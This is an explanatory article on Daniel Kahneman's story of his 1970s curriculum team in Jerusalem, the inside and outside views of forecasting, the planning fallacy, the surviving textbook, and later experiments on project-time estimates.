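# Kahneman's curriculum-project story and the outside view

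## What happened in Kahneman's curriculum team?

The curriculum-project story is an anecdote about forecasting that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told for more than thirty years. In the 1970s he led a team in Jerusalem that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. Its members expected to finish in about two years. One of them knew of similar teams, none of which had finished in under seven years, but he had not thought of them when he made his own estimate. The book took eight years. The episode led Kahneman to distinguish two ways of forecasting, the inside view and the outside view. Planners of large transport projects now use these terms, as do people who argue about when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive.

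Kahneman published the fullest version of the story in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), his book on judgment for general readers. By then he had been telling it in lectures several times a year, and some details differ between tellings.

### The people and the project

Kahneman (1934–2024) came from a family that lived in Paris, and he moved to Palestine with his mother and sister after his father died in 1944. According to the Nobel Prize website's entry *Daniel Kahneman*, he studied psychology at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem and at the University of California, and received his doctorate in 1961. In an interview with the decision-making author Annie Duke, *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, he recalled that he began working with the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969. They first studied how professional psychologists decide how many people to include in a study, found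 systematic mistakes, and went on to look for such mistakes in judgment generally. Kahneman received half of the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for bringing this kind of psychological research into the field.

A few years into his work with Tversky, Kahneman persuaded some officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making. He explained in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007), a class he gave to technology executives and scientists, that the course was to be taught without mathematics. He assembled a team to design the curriculum and write a textbook to submit to the ministry. The team consisted of several experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education.

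Fox (1929–2006) was the team's only professional curriculum developer. He came from Chicago, where he had left medical school to study education and had written his doctorate under Joseph Schwab, a philosopher of education and specialist in curricula. According to the Jewish Agency's obituary, *Seymour Fox (1929-2006)*, he ran the School of Education for 14 years, set up programs there in curriculum writing, and advised four Israeli ministers of education. The university later named the school after him, as Gravé-Lazi reported in *Hebrew University to name School of Education in honor of Seymour Fox* (2016). He was probably among the people in Israel best placed to know how such projects usually went.

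The team met every Friday afternoon for about a year. It outlined the syllabus in detail, wrote a couple of chapters, and tried out a few sample lessons in a classroom. Everyone thought the work was going well.

### The estimates

One Friday the team members were discussing how to estimate uncertain quantities, and Kahneman realized they could practise on themselves. He asked each person to write down how long the team would take to submit a finished draft of the textbook to the Ministry of Education.

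Kahneman's question named a definite event, the delivery of a complete draft, so that everyone was estimating the same thing. In *Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, he counted this among the things he had done correctly. He also asked for the answers in writing before anyone had discussed the matter, a method the team already planned to teach in the course. When a group begins by talking, early speakers tend to pull the others towards their own opinion, and whatever the others knew separately may never come out. Collecting private answers first and pooling them afterwards makes better use of what each member knows.

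Kahneman wrote the results on the blackboard. They clustered closely around two years. The lowest estimate was 18 months and the highest was 30.

The members had all reached their numbers in much the same way. They knew how many chapters the book would have and roughly how long the first two had taken, and they assumed the rest would go at the same pace. The more cautious members probably added a few months. Kahneman and Tversky later called this kind of forecast an *inside view*, meaning one built from the details of the case, such as its plan and its progress so far. Writing the estimates on slips had kept the members from copying one another, but it could not correct an error that they were all making independently. The close agreement on the blackboard was therefore weaker evidence than it must have looked.

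### The questions to Fox

Kahneman then asked Fox whether he could think of other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch, as theirs was doing. Fox could think of quite a few. Educators had recently introduced several new programs, including the "new math", a reform of how schools taught mathematics. Kahneman asked whether he knew the history of these teams in any detail, and Fox did for several of them.

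Kahneman then asked Fox to picture those teams when they had got about as far as this team had, and to say how much longer they had needed to finish their textbooks. The question excluded the year the team had already spent, so Fox's answer would cover only the remaining work, as the numbers on the blackboard did.

Fox was silent for a while and, as Kahneman remembered it, blushed. He said he had never realized it before, but a good many of those teams had never finished the job. Kahneman's team had not discussed the possibility of failure. Growing anxious, Kahneman asked what share had failed, and Fox said about 40%. Kahneman then asked how long the others had taken. Fox could not think of any team that had finished in less than seven years or needed more than ten.

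Out of ten teams like those Fox remembered, each with an outline and a couple of chapters done, about four would never deliver a book. The other six would deliver one seven to ten years later. None would finish within 30 months, the longest estimate anyone in the room had given.

This second forecast is an *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. Those cases are called the *reference class*, which here was the curriculum teams that Fox could recall. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, and the base rate of failure here was about 40%. Kahneman concedes that an informal survey from Fox's memory fell short of scientific standards, but he still thought it good enough to start from.

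It gave the team a *baseline prediction*, the forecast one would make about a case knowing only which class it belongs to. Kahneman's example is a woman about whom one knows only that she lives in New York City. The best guess at her height is the average height of women in the city. If one then learns that her son is the starting center on his high school basketball team, one should raise the guess from that average.

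To make this sort of adjustment, Kahneman lastly asked Fox how the team's skills and resources compared with those of the others. An unusually capable or well-supplied team might reasonably have expected to do better. Fox hesitated less this time: "We're below average, but not by much." Only a favorable comparison might have justified the two-year estimate, and Fox's answer meant that the proper forecast for this team was a little worse than the baseline.

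Fox, like everyone else, had written down an estimate of about two years, only minutes before he described other teams that had taken seven to ten years or had given up. When Kahneman told the story in 2007, an audience member suggested that Fox might have been tactful. Kahneman rejected this, saying that Fox "really didn't know". Fox had all the facts he needed to see that his estimate was hopeless, but he didn't connect them with it until somebody asked about the other teams. His answers seem to have surprised him as much as everyone else in the room.

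The other members did not know the history of curriculum projects, so they could not have produced the outside view by themselves. But they had not felt a need for it either. Each had written down a number without asking how other teams had fared, and Kahneman says that his own request for that information surprised him.

### What the team did next

The members discussed Fox's answers for a few minutes, without much purpose, then continued the book as though they had not heard them.

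According to Kahneman, the team all knew in one sense that seven years or more, with a 40% chance of failure, was a more believable forecast than the figures on the blackboard, but it did not feel real to them. They had a sensible plan and a year of steady progress, and they could not imagine what would make such a manageable project take so long. They could have concluded that writing a curriculum was much harder than it seemed, since so many other teams had failed or taken the better part of a decade, but that conclusion clashed with their own experience and they did not draw it.

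Events that nobody could have listed in advance delayed the work. Kahneman mentions divorces, illnesses, and crises in dealing with bureaucracies. Some only slowed the writing, while others led to long stretches in which the team got almost nothing done.

Kahneman divorced, remarried and left Israel before the book was finished. *Daniel Kahneman*, Princeton University's biographical page, dates his move from the Hebrew University to the University of British Columbia to 1978. By his account, the others completed the book eight years later, within the range Fox had given. The once-enthusiastic officials had by then lost interest. Kahneman called the textbook "completely worthless", and said in 2007 that somebody had printed some copies but nobody ever used them. When a listener asked him then whether the team had ended up among the 40% that never finished, he said it had not, since there was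 a book.

### The lessons Kahneman drew

Kahneman took three lessons from the episode, and it took him decades to arrive at all of them.

Kahneman saw at once that there were two different ways to forecast the same project. He told Duke that he had not been aware of the distinction until that day. As a psychologist, he was struck that one person had produced both forecasts in one meeting, and that they were far apart. The record of other teams had played no part in Fox's first estimate, not even as a starting point that he revised because this team seemed promising.

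The next lesson was that the team's estimates were too optimistic. Kahneman and Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for the tendency to forecast one's own project close to its best case, even when similar projects are known to have run late. In the book, Kahneman applies the term only to forecasts that are unrealistically close to the best case and could have been improved by consulting the statistics of similar cases. The estimates on the blackboard met both conditions. Two years would have been about right if the remaining chapters had gone as smoothly as the first ones and nothing had interrupted the work, and Fox knew the figures that would have corrected the estimate.

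Kahneman's other examples are cost overruns. A 2002 survey found that American homeowners who remodeled their kitchens had expected to pay $18,658 on average but paid $38,769. In 1997, planners expected the Scottish Parliament building to cost at most £40 million, but it had cost about £431 million when builders completed it in 2004. Besides honest optimism, Kahneman blames planners who understate costs to win approval and customers who keep adding to what they asked for. Neither of these last two explanations fits the Friday estimates well, since the members wrote them privately, for one another, about a task they had already defined.

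Kahneman was slowest to accept the lesson about the decision to continue. He calls the mistake *irrational perseverance*, which means carrying on with a project after learning that it is probably not worth finishing. He thinks the team should have quit that day, because none of its members would have agreed to spend that many more years on a book with a 40% chance of never appearing, though whether quitting was the better choice is open to argument. This mistake was separate from the planning fallacy. Kahneman says that Fox's figures cured him of the fallacy immediately, and that if pressed he would have called the earlier estimates absurd and admitted that the team ought at least to consider giving up. Nobody pressed him. The members had already put a year into the work, and stopping would have been embarrassing, most of all for him. There was also no crisis to force a decision, since the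 team had only learned some new facts about people they had never met.

For many years Kahneman told the story as one about Fox, with himself as the clever questioner. He recognized only late in life that he had been, in his words, "chief dunce and inept leader". The project had been his idea, and it had been his job to make the team discuss whether the project still made sense. The team never made another forecast of when it would finish while he was a member.

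## How well do the tellings and the surviving textbook agree?

Kahneman is the source for every detail of the Friday meeting. Four of his tellings, dating from 1993 to 2023, differ on when the project took place and how to count the years. A textbook that is probably the one his team wrote also survives in English translation. Other people wrote it, so it provides a check on his memory that doesn't depend on his own account.

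### The four tellings

The oldest of the four tellings is in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), an article about risk taking in organizations. The article uses the story to illustrate how people treat their own problem as unique and ignore the statistics of the past. Kahneman told the story again to his class of technology executives in July 2007, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* in 2011, and to Walker in April 2023.

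| Telling | When | The expert | Odds of failure | Seven to ten years, counted from | Fate of the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993 | 1976 | unnamed | about 40%, then "an even chance" | the stage the team had reached | finished some eight years later |
| Kahneman, 2007 | "early 70s" | the dean, unnamed | about 40% | unclear | took eight years to write; some copies printed, none used |
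| *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 2011 | a few years after 1969 | Seymour Fox | about 40% | the stage the team had reached, but see below | finished eight years later, never used |
| Walker, 2023 | about 50 years earlier | unnamed | about 40% | unclear | not mentioned |

The members' estimates, the failure rate, the completion times and the team's ranking are nearly the same in every version. But all four accounts come from Kahneman, so their agreement is much weaker confirmation than matching accounts from four team members would be. He said he had told the story many times, and a story told that often can keep the same numbers even if they were wrong to begin with.

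The dialogue varies more between tellings. In 1993 Kahneman presented the wording of both his question and the expert's reply as approximate, and the expert gave the failure rate and the completion times in a single answer. In the 2011 book the exchange is a quoted conversation, and Kahneman has to draw out the figures one question at a time. The later version is probably a reconstruction, though it contains the same information.

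Kahneman told his 2007 audience, "I don't know whether I remember the story or the event", just before saying that he thought Fox had blushed. He was surer of the "below average" answer, which he said he did remember. Sixteen years later he told Walker that Fox blushed "in my story".

In 1993, Kahneman and Lovallo wrote of an "even chance" only a few lines after giving the figure of 40%, and they didn't explain the difference. They may have been rounding, or they may have adjusted the figure because 40% of teams failed and a slightly below-average team should be somewhat more likely to fail. Kahneman went back to 40% in the later tellings.

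It is also uncertain when the seven to ten years began. In the 1993 and 2011 versions, Kahneman asked only about the remaining work. Yet in the 2011 book he also says that nobody on the team was willing to invest "six more years", which makes sense if the seven years included one the team had already worked. The difference hardly affects the comparison with the two-year estimate, which was far too short either way. It matters more for the claim that the outcome fell within Fox's range. The start of the eight years is unclear too. Kahneman said in 2007 that the textbook took eight years to write, and in 2011 that the team completed it eight years after the meeting.

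Only the 1993 article gives a definite year. The 2011 book places the project a "few years" after Kahneman began working with Tversky in 1969, which suggests the early or middle 1970s. *Beware the 'inside view'*, a magazine excerpt from the book, gives only "In the 1970s". The remark to Walker points to about 1973. Whether the story fits the textbook depends on a difference of three years.

### The surviving textbook

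In October 1982 the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences issued a prototype textbook, *An Elementary Approach to Thinking Under Uncertainty* (Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein, 1982). The institute thought the book could help train commanders and intelligence staff. Ruth Beyth-Marom had written the original Hebrew schoolbook, *Thinking under Uncertainty*, with Shlomit Dekel. She and Sarah Lichtenstein, an American psychologist who studied judgment, then translated it and adapted it for American students.

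The Hebrew book came from a center for teaching the humanities and social sciences within the Hebrew University's School of Education. The center worked on it with the curriculum center of the Ministry of Education and Culture, and the state of Israel held the copyright. In their preface, Beyth-Marom and Dekel trace the book to a lecture on bringing scientific ideas into schools, which Kahneman gave to graduate students in a seminar organized by Seymour Fox. They write that Kahneman and Fox then encouraged the development of a curriculum devoted solely to thinking under uncertainty.

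An English edition, *An Elementary Approach To Thinking Under Uncertainty* (Beyth-Marom, Dekel and colleagues, 1985), followed three years later. It kept the same eleven chapters, and Lichtenstein edited it. It also listed Ruth Gombo and Moshe Shaked as authors. They had edited the Hebrew text, tried it in their classes and written most of its exercises.

So the two men, the university department, the ministry and the subject all match Kahneman's story. Some details do not match so well:

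- Kahneman said the course was for high schools, while Beyth-Marom and Dekel wrote for junior high schools.
- They call the book "one product" of the curriculum, so there may have been others, perhaps including a separate text for older students.
- They credit Kahneman with a lecture and with encouragement. They do not mention that he led a team or drafted any chapters.
- Kahneman said that the team planned to teach the method of collecting private estimates from a group before any discussion. None of the headings in the 1982 table of contents refers to group judgment.

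None of these is a serious obstacle. Kahneman left before the work was finished, and the people who stayed could have rewritten his chapters, dropped a topic and chosen younger students. It would be stranger than any of these changes if the same department and the same ministry had produced two unrelated schoolbooks on such an unusual subject, both starting with Kahneman and Fox. The surviving textbook is probably the one in the story, but its preface doesn't prove it.

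### Did the book take eight years?

If it is the same book, the year 1976 and the eight years cannot both be right, at least on the ordinary meaning of "completed". Eight years after a 1976 meeting is 1984, and eight years after the start of the project, about a year before the meeting, is 1983. The Army had already issued the translation by October 1982.

Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein give no date for the Hebrew edition, so October 1982 is only the latest possible date. It must have appeared somewhat earlier, because the translators also had to find American examples. Even if the meeting took place in January 1976 and the translation took no time, the team would have had at most six years and nine months after the meeting to finish.

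An earlier start would remove the conflict. The eight years would have to begin by October 1974 at the latest, and probably some months before that. A meeting in 1973, the approximate date Kahneman gave Walker, would put completion in 1981. A meeting in the "early 70s" would also fit. But accepting an earlier start means preferring vague dates from later tellings to the one exact year, which Kahneman gave when the events were more recent.

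Kahneman might also have been counting the years until a later event, such as the ministry's printing of the final edition. Beyth-Marom could have translated a finished manuscript before the ministry issued it. But the Army report describes the original as a Hebrew book, and its preface uses the phrase "long before the textbook was ready", which suggests that the textbook was ready when the preface was written.

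If 1976 is the correct year, the team finished less than seven years after the meeting, which is faster than any team Fox could remember and below the range he gave. It might have been faster by a wide margin, since a Hebrew edition from 1979 or 1980 would also fit the documents. The original estimate of two years was probably still too low, because by Kahneman's account the book was unfinished when he left Israel, and he changed universities in 1978. A dated copy of the Hebrew edition would settle most of this.

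### Did anyone use it?

Kahneman said that nobody ever used the textbook, but teachers did use the material while the book was being prepared. Beyth-Marom and Dekel thank five junior high school teachers by name for having the courage to teach thinking under uncertainty before there was a textbook, and Gombo and Shaked tested the text on their own students.

*A curriculum to improve thinking under uncertainty* (Beyth-Marom and Dekel, 1983) describes the curriculum, discusses the problem of training teachers for it, and reports a small-scale evaluation.

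None of this contradicts Kahneman if he meant that schools did not adopt the finished book. Trial lessons and a small evaluation are normal parts of developing a curriculum, and a ministry can lose interest afterwards. But "never used" is misleading if taken literally, and "completely worthless" is hard to defend for a book that the US Army had adapted for its own training and that later appeared in an English edition. Kahneman had left years earlier and may not have followed what became of it.

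### What the book teaches

The textbook requires only rudimentary mathematics, as Kahneman had intended. The early chapters teach readers to define an uncertain question precisely, list the possible answers and express their confidence in each as a number. The later chapters explain how to use past cases to judge a new one, which is closer to what happened at the Friday meeting.

Chapter 7 is about the examples that come to mind when someone tries to estimate how common a thing is. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein treat these examples as a sample drawn from memory, and use an exercise to show how such a sample can mislead. Readers look once through a list of 29 names, write down the ones they remember, and decide whether the list contained more men or women. It contains 16 men and 13 women, but the women are very famous and the men less so, so most people recall more women and conclude that women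 were the majority.

The curriculum teams that Fox could think of were a sample from memory, and such samples are usually small and not random. In a random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, and picking one does not change the chances of the others. But people more easily recall things that are familiar, recent, dramatic or in line with what they already believe, and one recollection tends to bring up related ones.

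The chapter's practical advice is to ask whether your examples came from the whole population or only part of it, and whether you have some reason to remember one kind of case better than another. If you can guess the direction of the bias, you may be able to correct the estimate. People can't retrain their memories to recall cases at random, and they would be worse off if they could, since it is useful to remember important things and forget the rest.

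Chapter 8 explains how a percentage in a group becomes a chance for an individual. In a class of 30 men and 10 women, if every student is equally likely to arrive first, the chance that a man arrives first is 75%. When nobody knows the percentage in advance, one can estimate it from repeated trials. In the book's example, a thumbtack landed on its head in 30 of the first 100 throws, but from 200 throws onwards the share stayed close to 40%. The final count was 241 out of 600, so the chance that the tack lands on its head on the next throw is about 40%.

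Real questions are harder because someone has to choose the group. The textbook's "total group" is what Kahneman later called the reference class. In a made-up conversation in chapter 9, a Pentagon official asks a security officer whether a man he met from the Soviet consulate is likely to be a spy. She starts with 60% because she believes that about that share of the consulate's staff are spies. When she hears that the man works in the economic delegation, where spies are rarer, she lowers the figure to 25%. In the chapter's illustration, counting only members of the delegation who fly home every month raises it to 33%.

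Each added detail makes the group more like the man in question, but also smaller. Suppose he is bald, and only two earlier members of the delegation were both bald and frequent travelers, one of whom was a spy. A 50% estimate from those two cases would be worthless. The book therefore recommends using a detail only if you have a reason to think it changes the percentage. Old cases can also mislead. The previous five years are a better guide to the risk of burglary in midtown Manhattan than the previous hundred, because burglary has become much more common.

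With enough relevant details, no group remains. The textbook calls such cases "exceptional problems", and chapter 10 covers how to deal with them. One example is Dan, a hard-working high school senior who wants to become a doctor. His mother knows so much about him that she sees him as unique, and her hopes for him are hard to set aside when she estimates his chance of getting into medical school. Kahneman's team was in a similar position with its own book.

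The remedy is to ignore most of the details at first. One picks a fact or two for which there is a decent estimate of the percentage in a group, and uses that percentage as a preliminary estimate, which Kahneman later called a baseline prediction. Then one checks whether each remaining fact is new, is reliable, and really affects the chances. One drops the facts that fail, or gives them less weight, and moves the estimate up or down for the others. The size of each adjustment is a matter of judgment, and the book offers no formula for it.

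Kahneman questioned Fox in roughly this order, asking about the other teams before asking how his own compared with them. The preface does not indicate whether the team had worked out the method by the day of the meeting.

Chapter 10 also warns that people tend to stay too close to their starting figure, and it suggests repeating the exercise from a different one as a check. For a teenager who is getting into trouble, a school principal might start with the share of her students who end up with a police record, while a social worker might start with the share among young amphetamine users. If their final estimates are far apart, at least one of them has made a mistake.

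The last chapter works through an example with numbers. A man more than 6 feet 5 inches tall is either a bank president or a professional basketball player, and most people would put the chance that he is a player at around 95%. But there were about 15,000 bank presidents in the United States and only 276 players in the National Basketball Association. Before taking height into account, the chance that he is a player is therefore about 2%. If 2% of the bank presidents and 60% of the players are that tall, this leaves 300 presidents and 166 players, and the chance becomes

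166 / (300 + 166) ≈ 36%.

Height is strong evidence, since it raises the chance from 2% to 36%, but there are so many more bank presidents that he is still more likely to be one.

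## Why were the two forecasts so far apart, and what does one case prove?

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained why expert forecasts go wrong and proposed a way to correct them. Their method is related to the textbook's advice to start from a percentage in a group and then adjust it, but it is more technical. They wrote the paper as a report for the US Department of Defense and published it in a journal in 1979. If the Friday meeting took place in 1976, they finished the report within a year and a half of it.

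### Internal and external approaches

In their report, Kahneman and Tversky call what a forecaster knows about the case itself "singular information" and what the forecaster knows about how similar cases turned out "distributional information". For the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued from their earlier experiments that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scarce and unreliable. They called this an "internal approach" to prediction and its opposite an "external approach", which were earlier names for the inside and outside views.

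The internal approach tends to give forecasts that are too short. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Each kind of trouble is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high. If ten independent things could each delay a project, and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that something does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A planner could therefore be right to dismiss each of the ten and still be wrong about the finishing date. Adding a margin for slippage, as the cautious members of Kahneman's team probably did, is rarely enough, because people stay too close to the original estimate. The outside view doesn't require anyone to list what might go wrong, since the other teams' finishing times already include delays from events such as strikes and divorces.

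Kahneman later gave two more reasons why the team could not extrapolate from its first chapters. Those chapters were easier than the rest, and the members' commitment was probably at its peak when they wrote them, so the pace would have slowed even if nothing had gone wrong.

None of this explains why Fox ignored what he knew. According to the report, knowing a case well or being strongly involved in it makes it look unique, so people overlook the relevance of other cases. The wording of the question matters too. Someone asked what a new product will cost tends to add up the costs of its components, whereas being asked how far it will go over budget brings earlier overruns to mind. Kahneman's questions about his own team and about other teams differed in the same way. The forecasts were so far apart because they were based on almost entirely different facts.

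The terms "inside view" and "outside view" came later, and there are two accounts of who coined them. Kahneman credits himself and Tversky. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, a podcast for executives, Dan Lovallo said that he and Kahneman came up with the terms in about 1993, the year of their article on risk taking. The distinction is certainly older, since it is in the 1977 report, but Lovallo may well be right about the words. He also regrets them, because people take "outside" to mean a person from outside the organization, when he and Kahneman meant statistics. In the curriculum project, for example, the outside view came from Fox, who was an insider.

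### Correcting the two-year estimate

The report gives a procedure in five steps, for an expert working with an analyst. Applied to the team, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference class. Here it is the curriculum teams Fox remembered, at the stage Kahneman's team had reached.
2. Estimate how outcomes vary in the class. The teams that finished took seven to ten more years, so 8.5 years will do as the average.
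3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The team's was two years.
4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes. The measure is a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the estimates are useless and 1 if they predict perfectly.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, by more if *r* is low.

The last step uses a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

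In the report's example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that share (0.8) and subtracting 1 gives a rough value of 0.6 for *r*. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

Nobody measured *r* for curriculum teams. A value of 0.2 would mean that the members could tell which of two teams would take longer about 60% of the time, which seems reasonable for a first attempt at unfamiliar work. The result is

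8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years.

This is probably still too short. The formula corrects estimates that are too extreme, like the publisher's, but it assumes that estimates across the class are about right on average, which may not have been true of curriculum teams. If most teams also expected to need about two years, this team's two-year estimate didn't distinguish it from the others and should not have moved the forecast away from 8.5 years.

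Kahneman and Tversky suggest a check that exposes the problem. The expert estimates what share of cases in the class would have made a stronger impression than this one, and what share had a more extreme outcome than the one predicted. The formula suits the estimate if the two shares are about equal. Fox ranked the team slightly below average, so a little over half of the others would have looked stronger, but none had finished in two years. An estimate that matched his ranking might have been nine years, which the formula would correct to 8.5 + 0.2 × (9 − 8.5) = 8.6 years.

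The report also gives a formula for the range around a forecast: it should be √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for the class. With *r* at 0.2, it would be 98% as wide, so everything the members knew about their own project would have narrowed Fox's three-year range by about three weeks.

All these figures apply only to teams that finish. Suppose that 40% of teams never do, and that the others' finishing times are spread evenly between seven and ten years. Then 20% of all teams finish in each of the eighth, ninth and tenth years. It takes 9.5 years for half of all teams to finish, so 9.5 years is a better estimate than 8.5 of when a typical team will have a book.

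### Whether to quit

Kahneman thought the team should have quit that day. Fox did not say when the failed teams gave up, but suppose they did so after another four years. An average attempt then costs

0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.7 years.

Since only 60% of attempts produce a book, each finished book takes an average of 6.7 / 0.6, or about 11 years of a team's work. The members had expected it to take two. The year they had already worked doesn't matter to the choice between continuing and stopping, because they could not get it back by stopping.

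Whether the team should have gone on depended on how much the book was worth to them. If it was worth five years of their work, it made sense to continue if the project would take two years, but not if it would take 11. If it was worth 15, they should have continued even after hearing Fox. They could reasonably have valued it that highly, because they had been meeting on Friday afternoons, so a year of the project took much less than a year of anyone's working life. But Kahneman says none of them would have agreed to such terms, which suggests that they valued it less.

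They could also have worked a little longer and stopped later. This would have helped only slightly if all it did was let them catch failure sooner. A team that could recognize a hopeless project after one year instead of four would still spend about nine years per finished book, because successful attempts take so long.

A short trial might have been worth more as a test of whether this team was unusually fast. Suppose the book was worth five years of work, and six more months would show whether the team was on a two-year schedule. If it was, the team would come out three years ahead, and if not, it would lose half a year. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of being that fast is more than one in seven. None of Fox's teams had been that fast, but if he was thinking of only five, there would be a 46% chance that none of them were, even with a true rate of one in seven.

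So Kahneman overstated the case for quitting at once. The team did have strong reasons to set a date for deciding whether to quit, but it didn't do that either.

### The limits of one case

Kahneman called the outside view's accuracy in this case "surely a fluke" and did not count it as evidence for the method. Fox's range was three years wide, the eight-year figure is hard to reconcile with a 1976 meeting, and one book cannot show whether 40% was the right failure rate. Kahneman defended the outside view on the general grounds that, with a sensible reference class, it shows roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside view is not even close.

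The reference class was also small, and it came from one man's memory, a source the team's own textbook warns against. If "about 40%" meant two teams out of five, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 5% to 85%. If it meant four out of ten, the interval runs from 12% to 74%. These intervals assume a random sample, but Fox may have remembered dramatic failures more easily than ordinary successes, or he may never have heard of teams that gave up quietly. We can't tell which error was larger.

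People retell the cases that fit a lesson, so a collection of such stories would be weak evidence of how often the outside view is more accurate. If Fox had predicted seven to ten years and the team had finished in two, Kahneman would have had much less reason to tell the story.

The story is better evidence for a more modest claim, that an expert can know how similar projects went and still leave that knowledge out of his forecast. If Kahneman remembered the conversation correctly, this one example is enough to show that it can happen, regardless of when the book was finished.

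### Experiments

To find out how common the mistake is, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honors theses. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only about 30% of the students met their own best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as poorly as it could.

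The students' estimates were still informative, since those who predicted later dates generally finished later (*r* = 0.77). This makes the study a useful check on the 1977 formula. For a student who gave the average estimate of 33.9 days, the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, but such students could expect to take about 55. Most of the error remains because the whole group guessed low. Forecasting the overrun, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested for product costs, would work better here because it adds about 22 days to every estimate.

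In another study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about past problems. Fox's first estimate seems to have been typical.

The researchers then tried to get people to use their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual habits, and described how that might happen.

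| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| connected past work to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling the past had almost no effect on the students' forecasts by itself. Connecting it to the current task removed the optimism, but the forecasts were no more accurate, because estimates that were too late now offset those that were too early. A purely outside view would have done worse. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, and if they had all predicted that, their forecasts would have been about two and a half days too late on average.

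Another 123 students each received information about one person from the first group and predicted when that person would finish. These observers mentioned past performance far more often than the people doing the work did, but their predictions were 1.7 days too late on average, while the workers' were 1.3 days too early. An outsider judging Kahneman's team would probably have avoided the two-year estimate, but might have predicted that the project would take longer than it did.

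The five-step correction went largely untested for decades. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) cites Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 papers among experimental research showing that reference-class forecasts are more accurate. But Kahneman and Tversky had warned in their 1977 report that nobody had systematically evaluated its procedures.

A later experiment gives the idea clearer support. In *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules?*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019) paid people in Sydney to estimate how long a number puzzle would take them and then to solve it quickly. The instructions didn't mention that the numbers had decimals, so the puzzle looked easier than it was. Among the 96 people analysed, those who received no further information were typically off by 682 seconds. Those who were told the average time of earlier participants were typically off by 412 seconds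 if they learned it after making a first estimate, and by 184 seconds if they learned it before. The difference between 412 and 184 seconds could be due to chance. In the published version, *Improving the Accuracy of Project Schedules*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2021) reported that a more detailed description of the task also reduced underestimation but did not make the estimates more accurate.

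These participants had an exact average for the same task, a far better reference class than Fox could offer. Results are weaker when people have to rely on their own history. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, a dissertation that Buehler supervised, had people list similar projects and when they had finished each one. In three of four studies, with 1,425 participants in total, this made predictions for a new project less optimistic. Some groups became slightly too pessimistic. The predictions often had little relation to the finishing times people had just listed, so many people may simply have added some time.

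Thomas and König (2018) found in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* that having done a task mattered more for estimating its duration than knowing how long it had taken. Students who had formatted an essay a week earlier overestimated the time needed to do it again by 8% on average, while those who had built a toy castle underestimated the formatting time by 46%. Telling students how long their first task had taken made no difference.

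In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce an earlier finding that students made better forecasts after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam. Overall, the experiments show that optimism about one's own work is common and that considering past cases can reduce it. Whether the forecasts also become more accurate seems to depend on how closely those cases match the new one.

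### Rigged forecasts

All this assumes that forecasters are trying to be right. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, disputed that in *Delusions of Success* (2003), a reply to Lovallo and Kahneman's article on overoptimistic executives. He argued that planners often "cook" their forecasts to get a project started, and that the planning fallacy is a good explanation mainly where political pressure is insignificant.

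His evidence came from transport projects over 70 years. Urban rail lines cost 45% more than forecast on average and carried half the expected passengers, and the errors did not shrink over time. He argued that honest specialists would have learned from their mistakes. If forecasters are rigging the numbers, showing them the record of similar projects will not help much, because they have little reason to use it.

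Kahneman and Lovallo replied that experts do not necessarily learn from their own mistakes or from other people's. Kahneman and Flyvbjerg kept discussing the question privately and eventually agreed that both explanations are right. According to Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), their view is that honest error dominates when stakes and pressure are low, and deliberate distortion matters more as stakes and pressure rise.

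The Friday estimates, written on private slips, belong at the low end of that scale. The ministry had already agreed to the idea, so no approval depended on a low number. Some team members may have wanted to sound enthusiastic in front of Kahneman, but a wish to impress doesn't seem to explain such optimism in general. When Buehler and colleagues told some students that their predictions would be checked for accuracy, those students were just as optimistic as the others. Writing the estimates privately doesn't rule out wishful thinking, since people can also mislead themselves.

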